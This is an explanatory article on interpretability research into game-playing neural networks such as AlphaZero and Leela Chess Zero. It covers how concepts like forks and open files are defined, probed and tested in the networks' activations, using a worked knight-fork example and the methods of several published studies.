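# Interpreting the concepts inside game-playing neural networks

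## How game-playing networks work and what counts as a concept in them

A game-playing neural network takes a position in a board game and returns a preference among the possible moves. It learns the game through training, which adjusts millions of numerical weights until the moves are good, rather than from hand-coded knowledge. What it has learned is in those weights and in the intermediate numbers they produce as the network processes a position. Interpretability researchers look in those intermediate numbers for concepts a player would recognise, such as an open file, a pinned knight, or a threat that wins a rook two moves later. A player can see some of these in the position itself, but others exist only in a sequence of moves and replies.

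Board games suit this research because their rules are exact and chess engines already contain code that computes many of the ideas players talk about. A researcher can use that code to label a hundred thousand positions automatically. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues took much of their list of concepts in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) from such code.

Most of the work concerns chess. A square's name combines its column, or file (a to h), with its row, or rank (1 to 8). A move's name gives the piece and the square where it lands, so Ng6 is a knight to g6 and Rh4 a rook to h4, with x for a capture, + for check and # for checkmate. A ply is one move by one side. A line is a sequence of moves and replies, and the principal variation is the line judged best for both sides. In an example from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner,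 Kapur and colleagues, 2024), White gives up a knight with Ng6, a black pawn takes it, and Rh4# ends the game. Jenner and colleagues call each of these three plies a "move", so the "3rd move" in their experiments is White's second.

In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a straight run of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Go players surround territory and the opponent's stones, and Hex players try to join two opposite edges of the board. Sokoban is a single-player puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them.

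### From position to move

Older chess programs scored a position with features that people had written and weighted, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and then searched through millions of continuations. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, replaced the hand-written features with a neural network. Their system, DeepMind's AlphaZero, computes

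(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where s is the position, θ the network's weights, p a probability for each possible move and v an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The output p is the policy and v is the value. In chess the input is a stack of 119 grids of 8×8 numbers. Twelve of them mark where each side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand, the same twelve recur for seven earlier positions, and the rest cover such matters as repetitions and castling rights. The board always faces the side to move, so the network receives "my pieces" and "their pieces" rather than white and black.

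AlphaZero chooses its moves by running a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations, rather than simply playing the most probable move. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down a tree of possible moves, favouring those with a high policy probability, a high average value so far and few previous visits. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the resulting value updates the averages along the path. After all the simulations (800 in training), the share of visits each root move has received forms a new distribution, π. This is usually a better guide than p because it reflects hundreds of evaluated positions instead of one.

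Training closes the loop. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, choosing moves from π, and records the final result z. Gradient descent then changes the weights to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term moves the value toward the actual result. The second moves the policy toward the search's distribution. For example, if 600 of 800 visits went to one move, the target probability for that move is 0.75. The third keeps the weights small. AlphaZero started from random weights and trained this way on 44 million games of chess. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 champion program, without losing any. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

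Researchers can separate the policy from the search because one forward pass, a single run from position to output, gives a probability for every legal move. The policy also plays well without search. Jenner and colleagues point to a bot on the website Lichess that used only the policy of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, and reached ratings above 2600, which is below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

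When a network plays with search, a good move might come entirely from the explicit examination of continuations, so it would not show what the network itself computes. Without search, the network produces the move in a single pass. Training pushes it to reproduce in that pass what the search needed hundreds of evaluations to find. The network might do this with a large stock of pattern-based shortcuts, or it might compute something like lines of play internally, and Jenner and colleagues set out to find which. McGrath and colleagues left search out because they wanted to study the "intuitive" part of chess play. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, kept it in, reasoning that the network and the search each contribute to the choice of move.

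AlphaZero's superhuman results come from the network and search together, so a finding about the policy without search describes only the system's first guess. The policy also doesn't reflect all the information in the network. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, tested one Leela network on 10,000 puzzles. Playing the policy's top move solved 93.5% of them. Evaluating the position after every legal move and picking the best value solved 97.2%, but required one forward pass per move. When the policy's top move is wrong, the layers shared by the policy and value outputs may still contain the information needed to correct it.

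### The networks

A layer is one stage of the computation, and its activation is the list of numbers it produces for a given position. In the AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied there are 20 layers, and each activation holds 16,384 numbers, 256 for every square. Each layer copies the previous activation forward and adds a correction:

zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + gˡ(zˡ⁻¹))

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Because of the copying, something computed early can persist, and it makes sense to ask at which layer a concept first becomes readable. The corrections gˡ come from convolutions, small filters that combine each square with its immediate neighbours. Information therefore crosses the board one square per convolution, which is awkward in a game where a queen can cross it in one move. Silver and colleagues conceded that chess suits this design less well than Go does.

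Leela's newer networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models. The version in Jenner and colleagues' study has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token, which in a language model would be a word or part of one. Each square has its own 768 numbers at every layer. Each layer has 24 attention heads, components that carry information directly between any two squares. A move's score depends only on the final numbers at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, so if the network represents a rook arriving on h4 later in the line, h4 is the natural place to look. Jenner and colleagues also retrained the network slightly so that it needed only the current position. Otherwise they would have had to invent a game history for every board they altered.

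*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small language model trained to continue lists of Othello moves legally, not to win. AlphaZero and Leela receive the board position as input, but Othello-GPT receives only the moves, so if it represents the discs at all, it has to work out the colour of each one from those moves. Yuan and Søgaard extended the experiment to seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). Such evidence bears on whether a network tracks the current position. Jenner and colleagues rightly treat this as separate from look-ahead, since a model could track the board perfectly without looking ahead.

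The Maia chess models predict the move a human at a chosen skill level would play, instead of the best move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) presented the first of them. Skill is measured by Elo rating, which runs from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans. The original Maia used a separate network for each band of ratings, and *Maia-2* (2024) replaced these with one model that adapts to the ratings of both players. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues built on the square-token design, encodes a rating k as a blend of a "weak" and a "strong" vector. The weak vector has weight (5000 − k)/5000, so a rating of 1500 puts 70% of the weight on it. Maia-3 correctly predicts the human's move in 57.1% of 884,049 test positions. The move a Maia model should predict is often a mistake, so a concept inside it may be there to predict where people go wrong.

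The Sokoban agents are recurrent, meaning they carry activations from one time step to the next, whereas AlphaZero and Leela start fresh with each position. Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan is only the agent's own future moves.

### What counts as a concept

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes the network's input and returns a number. Their example is the bishop pair. A bishop never leaves the colour of square it starts on, and players value having one of each:

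c(z⁰) = 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise

Here z⁰ is the input. Other concepts take a range of values. Examples are the difference in the number of pawns and Stockfish 8's internal scores for mobility, threats and king safety. The team added 116 functions of its own, covering forks (one piece attacking two others), pins (a piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it), contested files and details of pawn structure.

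This definition is useful because the concept exists independently of any network. The same function applies to every layer and every stage of training, and once the code is fixed, nobody can dispute whether the concept is present in a position. But the definition allows any function to count as a concept, even the number of pieces on files whose letter is a vowel. A search that starts from written functions can also find only the concepts somebody thought to write.

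Schut and colleagues wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack, for which no such function exists. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge". "Knowledge" means that the information helps to solve a task, as knowing what a beak is helps someone identify birds, and "unit" means that it includes nothing irrelevant. In practice, they look for a vector v in a layer's activation space that satisfies certain constraints while keeping ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, as small as possible, which leaves most entries at zero. The vector then counts as a concept only if teaching it to another agent helps that agent with a task. The vowel count would fail this test, and the bishop pair would pass only if learning it made a student play better. This standard is more demanding but less stable, because a sound concept can fail with a poor student or an unsuitable task.

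Both groups assume that concepts are linear, meaning that each corresponds to a direction in activation space, called a concept vector. A weighted sum of the numbers in an activation measures how strongly the concept is present. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but defend it by pointing to the wide range of concepts that linear methods have recovered from networks in many fields. They accept that they may miss concepts with a non-linear form.

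Linear methods can miss a concept even when a layer holds the information needed to work it out. Suppose each side has one bishop left, and a layer stores the square colour of White's bishop in one number and of Black's in another. Players care whether the two colours differ, because endgames with opposite-coloured bishops are often drawn. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates "different" from "same", so a linear method will fail unless some layer has computed the comparison and stored it separately. A linear search can also fail because the concept is badly described. In the original Othello-GPT work, linear methods did poorly at classifying each square as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a linear code in the same kind of model by classifying discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent.

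### Decodable, used, understood

"The network knows about the bishop pair" can mean that information about the bishop pair can be read from the network's activations, that this information affects its moves, or that its representation matches something a person can understand. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The claim that a concept can be decoded from a network is the easiest to establish and the easiest to overrate. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "bishop pair", from a network's activations. A sparse dictionary needs no labels. It is a set of learned features, only a few of them active at once, that together rebuild a layer's activations or output. But as McGrath and colleagues point out, a network cannot add information that was absent from its input. The raw input grids already contain the bishop pair,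 and the layers can put that information into a form that a simple decoder can extract. "Decodable" therefore always means decodable by a decoder of limited power. With a strong enough decoder the claim becomes empty: a full chess engine attached to the input could decode the winning line, but the engine would have worked it out, not the network.

Decoding a concept from a network's activations also does not show that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes show only correlation, since a network may carry forward information that no later layer uses. To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers intervene in its computation and observe how the output changes. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another input, while steering adds or removes a feature's direction during a forward pass.

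Networks also use concepts to different degrees. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined chess puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favour the winning move but its final output favours another. In these positions, the later moves of the winning line could be decoded from the network, and interfering with their representations changed the winning move's probability. These representations therefore affected the output, but something else outweighed them.

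Whether people understand a concept is a separate question from whether a network uses it. People can understand the bishop pair well even if the network doesn't use it, and the network can depend on a feature that nobody can name. Schut and colleagues therefore tested their concepts with four grandmasters. Even a familiar label leaves room for doubt, because the code that defines a concept often simplifies what players mean by the word. For example, a probe that predicts Stockfish's king-safety score has found Stockfish's version of king safety, which a grandmaster may or may not accept.

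## Deciding whether a concept describes a position or a sequence of moves

A player who says there is a fork may mean that a knight attacks two pieces now, or that White has a move that wins a rook whatever Black replies. A researcher looking for forks in a network has to choose between these meanings before labelling positions, because they call for different labels and evidence. Schut and colleagues define a static concept as one that involves a single state, and a dynamic concept as one found in a sequence of states. In their driving example, being on the highway is static and accelerating is dynamic. Their chess example of a static concept is "space", which Stockfish measures using the number of safe squares a side's knights and bishops have on the four central files.

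A static concept, or board-state feature, is one that a fixed rule can detect from a single position. A dynamic concept, or multi-move pattern, is defined by how a sequence of moves and replies unfolds. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, makes the same distinction and argues that methods which read a single hidden state cannot interpret planning. That claim is too strong if the activations for one position can already represent later moves, as Jenner and colleagues argue.

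### The full-information objection

Chess has no hidden information and no element of chance, so the current position determines how every tactic will turn out with best play. Enough calculation will reveal whether a fork wins a rook, for example. The comparison with the car is therefore misleading, because no amount of work on a photograph of a car will reveal whether it is accelerating. McGrath and colleagues note that the current position, together with facts such as castling rights, captures the full state of the game, and that also giving AlphaZero the preceding positions improves its play only marginally.

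The objection can take an exact form. Let m(s) be White's material minus Black's in position s, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. With White to move, "White can win a rook within three plies" is then

F(s) = max_a min_b max_a′ [ m(s, a, b, a′) − m(s) ≥ 5 ]

where a is White's move, b is Black's reply, a′ is White's next move, and m(s, a, b, a′) is the material difference after all three. The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Each "max" means that one good White move is enough, and the "min" means that the result must hold against every Black reply. F takes a position and returns a number, so it is a concept under McGrath and colleagues' definition, exactly as the bishop pair is.

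A position already contains the information needed to work out the result of a fork, so information alone can't separate concepts about positions from concepts about sequences of moves. But McGrath and colleagues point out that an image contains the same information after someone scrambles its pixels or encrypts it, and people still find the original much easier to understand. The result of a fork is hidden in a position in roughly the same way. The two kinds of concept can therefore still be distinguished by how much work it takes to get the answer from the position.

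Part of that work is search. Code that detects the bishop pair only has to read the squares, whereas code that computes F has to generate White's moves, Black's replies and White's next moves. One could also call a three-ply search a "fixed rule", so the definition of a board-state feature separates these two cases only if the rule may not try out moves.

Multi-move concepts also depend on the opponent's replies. "White can give check" is true if a checking move exists, but "White can win a rook" is true only if some move works against every Black reply. Multi-move labels are easy to get wrong because a single overlooked reply, which may come from a piece far from the action, changes the correct label from 1 to 0.

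A position can also belong to a multi-move pattern because of its place in a line. Duration alone is weak evidence of such a pattern, because a pin can last for twenty moves, yet code can detect it in each position without knowing what came before. A concept can also depend on several plies without any search, as the method in Banaee and Lowry's *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (2025) shows. They score every position of a recorded game on seven measures, including mobility, pressure and space, and treat the game as a path through the resulting space. They recognise a strategy such as a king attack only if the path stays inside a marked region for consecutive moves while heading for its centre. In a 1962 game between Tal and Hecht, White's path stayed in the king-attack region for three consecutive moves, at a point where expert commentary also describes an assault. The evidence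 is thin, since it comes from individual annotated games and the researchers drew the regions by hand. The paper also describes the attacker's vulnerability as low in one passage and high in another.

The labeller has to search ahead, consider replies and check whether a concept persists, but the network may not do the same. It might recognise a winning fork by a learned shortcut that involves nothing like a search. Classifying a concept as describing a position or a sequence of moves therefore determines what evidence a claim about it needs, but not how the network computes it.

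### One fork, two bishop squares

White has a king on g1 and a knight on d5. Black has a king on e8, a rook on a8 and a bishop, and it is White's move. The knight can go to c7, where it gives check and attacks the rook.

The two positions differ only in where Black's bishop stands. When it is on a3, Black has five legal replies to Nc7+, all king moves, and White answers each with Nxa8. When it is on a5, Black can also reply Bxc7, which takes the knight and gives up nothing in return.

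| Label | Bishop on a3 | Bishop on a5 |
|---|---|---|
| Material, White minus Black | −5 | −5 |
| Open files | all eight | all eight |
| Pinned pieces | none | none |
| White's king in check | no | no |
| White has a checking move | yes | yes |
| A knight on c7 would attack king and rook | yes | yes |
| Black's bishop attacks c7 | no | yes |
| Legal replies to Nc7+ | 5 | 6 |
| White can win a rook within three plies | yes | no |

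Suppose a researcher trains a detector on fork geometry, meaning that a knight attacks two more valuable pieces or can reach a square from which it would. The detector gives the same answer for both positions, so in one of them it is wrong about whether the fork wins the rook. It will score exactly 50% on any set of pairs built this way. McGrath and colleagues' knight-fork rule has the same limitation. It returns "true" if an unpinned knight attacks two pieces from among the enemy rooks, queens and king, without checking whether the knight can be captured. After Nc7+, it returns "true" with the bishop on either square. The rule is adequate for describing which pieces attack which, but a probe trained on it provides no evidence that the network distinguishes good forks from bad ones.

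Ordinary game positions can hide the failure. If 80% of the available forks in a test set won material, a detector that looked only at geometry would be right about 80% of them. That would be the floor, the accuracy a probe could reach from simpler information without the computation under test.

Adding a condition that no enemy piece attacks the forking square sorts this pair correctly, since "Black's bishop attacks c7" is a board-state feature that differs between the two positions. The rule still fails in other positions. The guarding piece may be pinned and unable to capture, or the king's forced move may uncover a check against White, which gives Black time to save the rook. Each further condition adds another of Black's replies to the rule, and a rule that covered all of them would amount to the search.

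Pairs of nearly identical positions have long been used to test chess networks. *DeepChess* (2017) used hand-made pairs in which only one position had a given feature, starting with a missing piece and going on to imbalances such as a rook against a knight and a bishop. A pair that tests for a multi-move pattern has to keep the obvious features the same and vary the outcome instead.

One pair is not enough, because a probe could learn "bishop on a5" and get both positions right. A second pair tests for this by keeping the bishop on a5 and adding a black pawn. The bishop can still capture on c7 if the pawn is on b7, but a pawn on b6 blocks it, so the fork works again. A change that should make no difference is also useful, such as moving the bishop from a3 to b2, which leaves the fork sound. If a detector's score changes as much for this move as for the move to a5, the detector is probably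 responding to the bishop rather than the refutation.

The label also depends on how deep the search goes. In the a3 position, Black can answer Nc7+ with Kd8, and Nxa8 with Bc5+. The knight in the corner then has no safe square, and Black's king goes over and captures it. White gains 5 points over three plies but only 2 over ten, a rook for a knight. Both numbers are correct, so the label "the fork wins material" is incomplete unless it includes the depth and the amount.

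### A sorting procedure

The table below lists these considerations as questions to ask from left to right. If code can label a position without trying any moves, the concept is a board-state feature and the remaining questions are unnecessary. Otherwise, the other columns show what the label has to include.

| Concept | Can code label one position without trying moves? | Does it tie several plies together? | Must it take account of replies? | Kind |
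|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Yes | No | No | Board-state |
| Open file | Yes | No | No | Board-state |
| Piece pinned to its king | Yes | No, though it may last | No | Board-state |
| Check | Yes | No | No | Board-state |
| Available fork that wins a rook | No, it takes three plies | Yes | Yes | Multi-move |
| Go ladder | No, it can take dozens of plies | Yes | Yes | Multi-move |
| Prophylactic plan | No, it needs the line the plan prevents | Yes | Yes | Multi-move |

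In a Go ladder, the attacker leaves a group of stones with one free neighbouring point, the defender extends the group, and the two moves repeat. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach either the edge, where the group dies, or another of the defender's stones, which saves it. That distant stone plays the same part as the bishop on a5. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) mentions the ladder as something AlphaZero appeared unable to follow through fully, despite its strength.

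A prophylactic plan stops something the opponent wants to do. In one of Schut and colleagues' puzzles, AlphaZero plays Qd2, partly to prevent a black knight from going to e4. If the plan succeeds, the knight never goes there, so the line actually played doesn't contain the event that explains the move. A labeller has to look at a line in which White plays something else and the knight reaches e4. Prophylaxis is therefore the clearest case of a concept that can't be identified from a single position or even a single line.

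### Mixed cases

Some labels that researchers treat as static involve a little look-ahead. One of McGrath and colleagues' functions detects a mate threat by checking whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn. The code has to try each of the opponent's moves and check whether any reply escapes mate. Stockfish's threat score also depends on whether a pawn can safely advance and attack a more valuable piece. Recording the depth of such labels, one ply here, is more useful than arguing about whether to call them static.

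Labels that leave out look-ahead altogether can also be misleading. McGrath and colleagues examined positions where their probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was badly off. In every one of these that Stockfish scored as bad for the side to move, that side could capture the enemy queen. The label probably counted the queen at its full value, while the network's activations already reflected its impending capture. If so, the large errors arose because a static label describes such positions badly.

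Labels can also come from the record of a game. McGrath and colleagues label positions by whether a player *can* capture on a given square and, separately, by whether a capture there *happened* on the next move. The rules of chess determine the first label, but the second depends on what one person chose to do, so two games that reach the same position can give it different labels. The second label is therefore not strictly a function of the position, and a probe that predicts it is partly predicting human habits.

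Recaptures involve a sequence of past moves, so code needs the previous position to detect one but doesn't need to search. A probe may find recaptures easily because the standard inputs to AlphaZero and Leela include earlier positions, which show them almost directly. A researcher can check this by keeping the current board fixed and changing the history.

For some patterns in Hex, people have already searched the possible moves. A bridge consists of two stones of one colour with two empty cells between them, either of which would join the stones. If the opponent fills one cell, the owner fills the other. Lovering and colleagues call stones "virtually connected" when the connection holds even against perfect play. The meaning of a bridge therefore involves every reply, but a program can find one by matching a small template. The shape of a knight fork in chess gives no such guarantee. A probe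 that detects bridges shows that the network represents the template, not that it works through the replies. Dead cells, which cannot affect the result whichever player fills them, are difficult to identify in general. Known templates make some of them easy to find, so a label built from templates covers only those cases.

Finally, the same name can cover both kinds of concept. Schut and colleagues mention open files among their Stockfish concepts, which they fit as static. They also use the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles grouped by theme, which includes open files. Each of the 100 positions for that theme comes with a move that puts the idea into practice, and they fit the theme as dynamic by comparing lines of play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) instead trains classifiers to decide whether a theme from the suite is present. Such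 a classifier could succeed by recognising the sort of position used in open-file puzzles, even if the network encodes nothing about how to use the file. Sharing the label "open files" is therefore not enough to make results from the two methods comparable.

Sandmann and colleagues take an intermediate approach. They compute how each move changes Stockfish's 93 static scores and weight the changes by the probability a policy assigns to the move. This looks only one ply ahead, so it ignores replies. It could show that the policy favours moves that increase mobility, but it would miss the point of Nc7+, which changes no material until two plies later. A change of zero is also ambiguous, because a bishop score stays at zero if there are no bishops on the board.

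### Divisions that cut across this one

Whether a concept is strategic or tactical is a separate question from whether it describes a position or a sequence of moves. Tactics concern immediate, concrete gains, and strategy concerns longer-term aims such as better squares for the pieces. Schut and colleagues record this distinction in a separate column when they describe their datasets, and count the Stockfish concepts as both strategic and tactical. Among board-state features, a pin is tactical and an isolated pawn is strategic. Among multi-move patterns, a winning fork is tactical, and preventing a knight from reaching e4 is usually strategic. Published labels need care because, as Banaee and Lowry complain, chess literature often conflates strategy with tactical motifs.

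The distinction between short-term and long-term concepts is different from the one between positions and sequences of moves. Lovering and colleagues call a Hex concept short-term if using it is enough to win the game, so the same bridge can be short-term or long-term, depending on whether it already connects to the player's edges. Chess writers also use "dynamic" loosely for active, attacking play. *DeepChess* reports that its network prefers positions with "dynamic attacking opportunities", which refers to positions that offer an attack, not to concepts defined over a sequence of moves.

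### What each kind requires

For a board-state feature, code can label which positions have it, and the natural contrast is with positions that lack it but are otherwise as similar as possible. To test whether the feature has a causal effect, researchers can steer along its direction and check whether the policy changes on moves where the feature should matter. For instance, strengthening "open file" might raise the probability of rook moves to that file. A general change in the policy would be much weaker evidence, since almost any large disturbance of the activations can produce one.

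Testing for a multi-move pattern requires labels from a search with a stated depth and threshold. It also requires contrasts, either between positions with the same geometry but different outcomes or between lines of play. Schut and colleagues compare the line AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected, and look for a direction in the activations that scores consistently higher along one than the other. Poupart pairs the activations of the starting position with those of a later position from a good or a rejected line, to separate what was there at the start from what the line adds. Because the board is always oriented to the side to move, similar boards can be encoded quite differently for White and Black. Poupart therefore suggests pairing starting positions with later ones in which the same side is to move.

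The fork pair also allows a causal test. A researcher runs the network on the a3 position and uses activation patching to insert activations from the a5 position at chosen squares and layers. If the policy uses the refutation, the probability of Nc7+ should fall, and by more than it does when the inserted activations come from the harmless b2 position. Even if it does, the network may represent the reply Bxc7, or it may only store the fact that Black's bishop attacks c7, which is a board-state feature. To distinguish these possibilities, the researcher has to intervene on something that belongs only to the later part of the line, such as the knight's arrival on a8.

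## Detecting board-state features with labelled positions

To test whether a network represents open files, a researcher can write a rule that detects them, run the network on many positions, and check whether a simple function of its activations reproduces the rule's output. Researchers had already used these functions, called probes, on image and language networks when McGrath and colleagues applied them to AlphaZero. They tracked chess concepts across every layer and over a full training run, and later studies of game-playing networks have borrowed much of their procedure.

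### From a labelling rule to a score

Researchers need to choose the labelling rule carefully because a probe can succeed by using any shortcut the labels allow. For example, if the label is "there is an open file", meaning a file without pawns, a probe could score well by roughly counting pawns, because most endgames have an open file and most openings do not. "The d-file is open" is a better label, especially if the researcher matches the positive and negative positions for the number of pawns.

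McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large archive. They computed labels and activations for every position and removed duplicates. For concepts with a range of values, they sampled 100,000 positions to train the probes, 30,000 to choose the probes' settings and 30,000 to test them. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the sets so that half the positions had the concept. Without balancing, a probe for a concept that occurs in 5% of positions could be right 95% of the time by always outputting "no". Rare concepts had fewer training positions, but always at least 50,363.

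Consecutive positions in a game differ by a single move, so a probe may do well on a test position because its training set included the position just before it. The problem is probably small in this study, which used 160,000 positions from 100,000 games, an average of 1.6 per game. A study that takes many positions from each game should keep all positions from the same game in the same set, either training or test.

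The probes use the same positions for every layer and every stage of training, so any change in a probe's score comes from a change in the network. If each version of AlphaZero supplied positions from its own games, differences between the positions could also change the score.

For each layer, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the 16,384 numbers in the activation z:

g(z) = w·z + b

Here w holds one weight for each number and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the sum goes through σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns it into a probability. The weights minimise

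(1/N) Σₙ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

over the N training positions, where cₙ is the label of position n. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises the total size of the weights and drives most of them to zero, which makes the probe sparse. A larger λ gives a sparser probe, and the researchers chose λ separately for each probe using the validation positions.

Sparsity keeps the probe from computing the concept itself, but it can also hide information in the layer. McGrath and colleagues imagine a layer with one number per square, which is positive when that square holds an enemy queen that can be captured. A probe needs 64 weights to read this concept fully. A sparse probe may keep only the weights for squares where players often capture queens, so it will miss captures on other squares even though the layer represents them all.

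The score comes from held-out positions. For a concept with a range of values it is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average label. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts the researchers used 2 × accuracy − 1, which puts guessing at 0 and perfection at 1, so a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

They compared these scores with two controls. In the first, they fitted the same kind of probe to the network's input to measure how much of the concept a linear rule can recover before the network does any processing. In the second, they replaced the labels with random numbers. Nothing in a position predicts a random number, so a good score on held-out positions would point to a fault in the procedure.

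### Where and when concepts become readable

McGrath and colleagues repeated the procedure at all 20 layers and at many checkpoints (saved copies of the network) over a million training steps. This gave each concept a grid of scores, which they call a what-when-where plot. For Stockfish's total evaluation, r² was very low early in training. It began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, passed 0.75 by layer 10 at 64,000 steps, and levelled off at about 128,000. Many concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's opening play was also changing quickly. A second training run produced very similar results.

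In the trained network, probes for check and for the capture of a queen improved over the first several layers. This is partly because each convolution carries information only one square, so the network needs several layers to connect a bishop with a queen at the far end of a diagonal. Probes can detect captures by nearby pieces in earlier layers than long-range captures. Scores should therefore rise gradually with depth even in a network that only traces how the pieces move. The score for mate threats kept rising through the whole network, which the researchers took as evidence of at least one move of look-ahead.

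Other concepts became harder to read in later layers. For Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance scores, r² peaked at an early layer of the trained network and then dropped sharply. The network may use this information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or it may re-encode the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A researcher who examined only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the network had never represented these concepts.

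The results for material also show a weakness in the comparison with the input. Each side's piece count was readable everywhere, including from the input and before any training. The difference between the two sides' material became readable only after training, although subtraction is linear. An unrestricted linear probe could read the difference perfectly from the input by giving a weight to every piece on every square, but the sparsity penalty kept the sparse probe from using that many weights. So when a sparse probe does better on a layer than on the input, the network may only have gathered scattered information into a few numbers. Fitting a second probe to the input with a weaker penalty helps distinguish this from harder computation.

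Several pawn concepts scored poorly at every layer. This may be another effect of sparsity, because pawns outnumber every other kind of piece and a probe needs many weights to cover them. McGrath and colleagues therefore set no threshold for counting a concept as present. They trust sharp jumps to high scores more than any single value.

### When the label is the problem

A low score may also mean that the label poorly describes what the network has learned. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, found an example in Stockfish. Since version 12, Stockfish has been able to evaluate positions with a small neural network called NNUE instead of its hand-written function. NNUE does not propose moves. Because Stockfish 14.1 contained both evaluators, the researchers could label 100,000 positions with concepts from the hand-written function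 and look for those concepts in the network.

They used ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights and so spreads the weight over many numbers instead of concentrating it on a few. They probed the input and the output of the first hidden layer. After that layer, the network sends each position through one of eight branches depending on how many pieces remain, which makes probing difficult.

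Every concept was easier to read after the hidden layer than from the input. The largest contrast was between "winnable", which lowers the evaluation of endgames known to be hard to win, and "space". The reading score for "winnable" more than quadrupled, while the one for "space" hardly changed. This matched how much each concept helped to explain the network's evaluations, as measured by Shapley values, which average how much r² improves when a concept joins each possible combination of the others. "Winnable" contributed 0.187 and "space" 0.002. The paper calls "space" the least important concept, though its figures show lower separate scores for queens, pawns and knights.

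King safety scored poorly, and its Shapley value was 0.019 for the network against 0.086 for the hand-written function. The network appears to evaluate king safety in its own way rather than neglect it, and Stockfish's formula is a poor label for this concept in the network. When Pálsson and Björnsson inspected positions where the two evaluators disagreed about which side was clearly better, the network's evaluations of attacks were more realistic. The hand-written function often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately. A linear combination of all the hand-written concepts explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations, so these concepts leave out much of what the network computes.

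Many Go concepts have no standard formula, so Tomlin, He and Klein labelled positions in two ways in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022). First, they wrote rules that let a program find four patterns on the board. These included walls, defined as four adjacent stones of one colour in a row, and eyes, defined as empty points surrounded by one colour. Second, they collected 9,524 games that volunteers had reviewed for weaker players, with 458,182 comments, and recorded which of 30 common Go terms each comment used. A position counted as positive for "atari", a threat to capture on the next move, if the reviewer's comment on it used the word.

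They fitted probes to every layer of two networks. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games, and the other, ELF OpenGo, had learned through reinforcement learning, like AlphaGo Zero. They scored the probes by ROC AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes for the rule-based labels averaged 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, and did best in early layers. Probes for the comment-based labels averaged only 0.68 and 0.70, and did best in later layers.

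Tomlin and colleagues suggest that the later layers hold abstractions like those in the comments. But the two kinds of label differ in more than abstraction. A rule for eyes marks every eye, while reviewers often don't mention eyes and ataris because both players can see them. The comment label therefore records whether a reviewer thought the eye was worth mentioning. This depends on what matters in the position, which the policy also has to determine near its output. Testing only positions that contain an eye, and training the probe to predict whether the reviewer mentions it, would help to separate the two explanations.

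Comment labels are also noisy. Probes in both networks scored 0.91 for "pincer", a simple corner pattern, but only 0.69 and 0.73 for "atari". The 60 non-Go words tested as a control were generally much harder to predict, but "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, well above "atari", presumably because reviewers use the word more in certain kinds of position. A high score for one Go term is therefore weak evidence that a network represents the concept, unless the score exceeds those of ordinary words.

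### Ranking positions instead of classifying them

A probe tries to predict the label itself. Schut and colleagues ask for something less: a direction along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it. For a static concept, they look for the vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ for every pair

where z⁺ is the activation of a position with the concept and z⁻ that of a position without it. With 50 positions of each kind there are 2,500 pairs, so a few labels give many constraints. A vector of zeros satisfies all these inequalities trivially, so a working version also has to demand some gap between the two sides.

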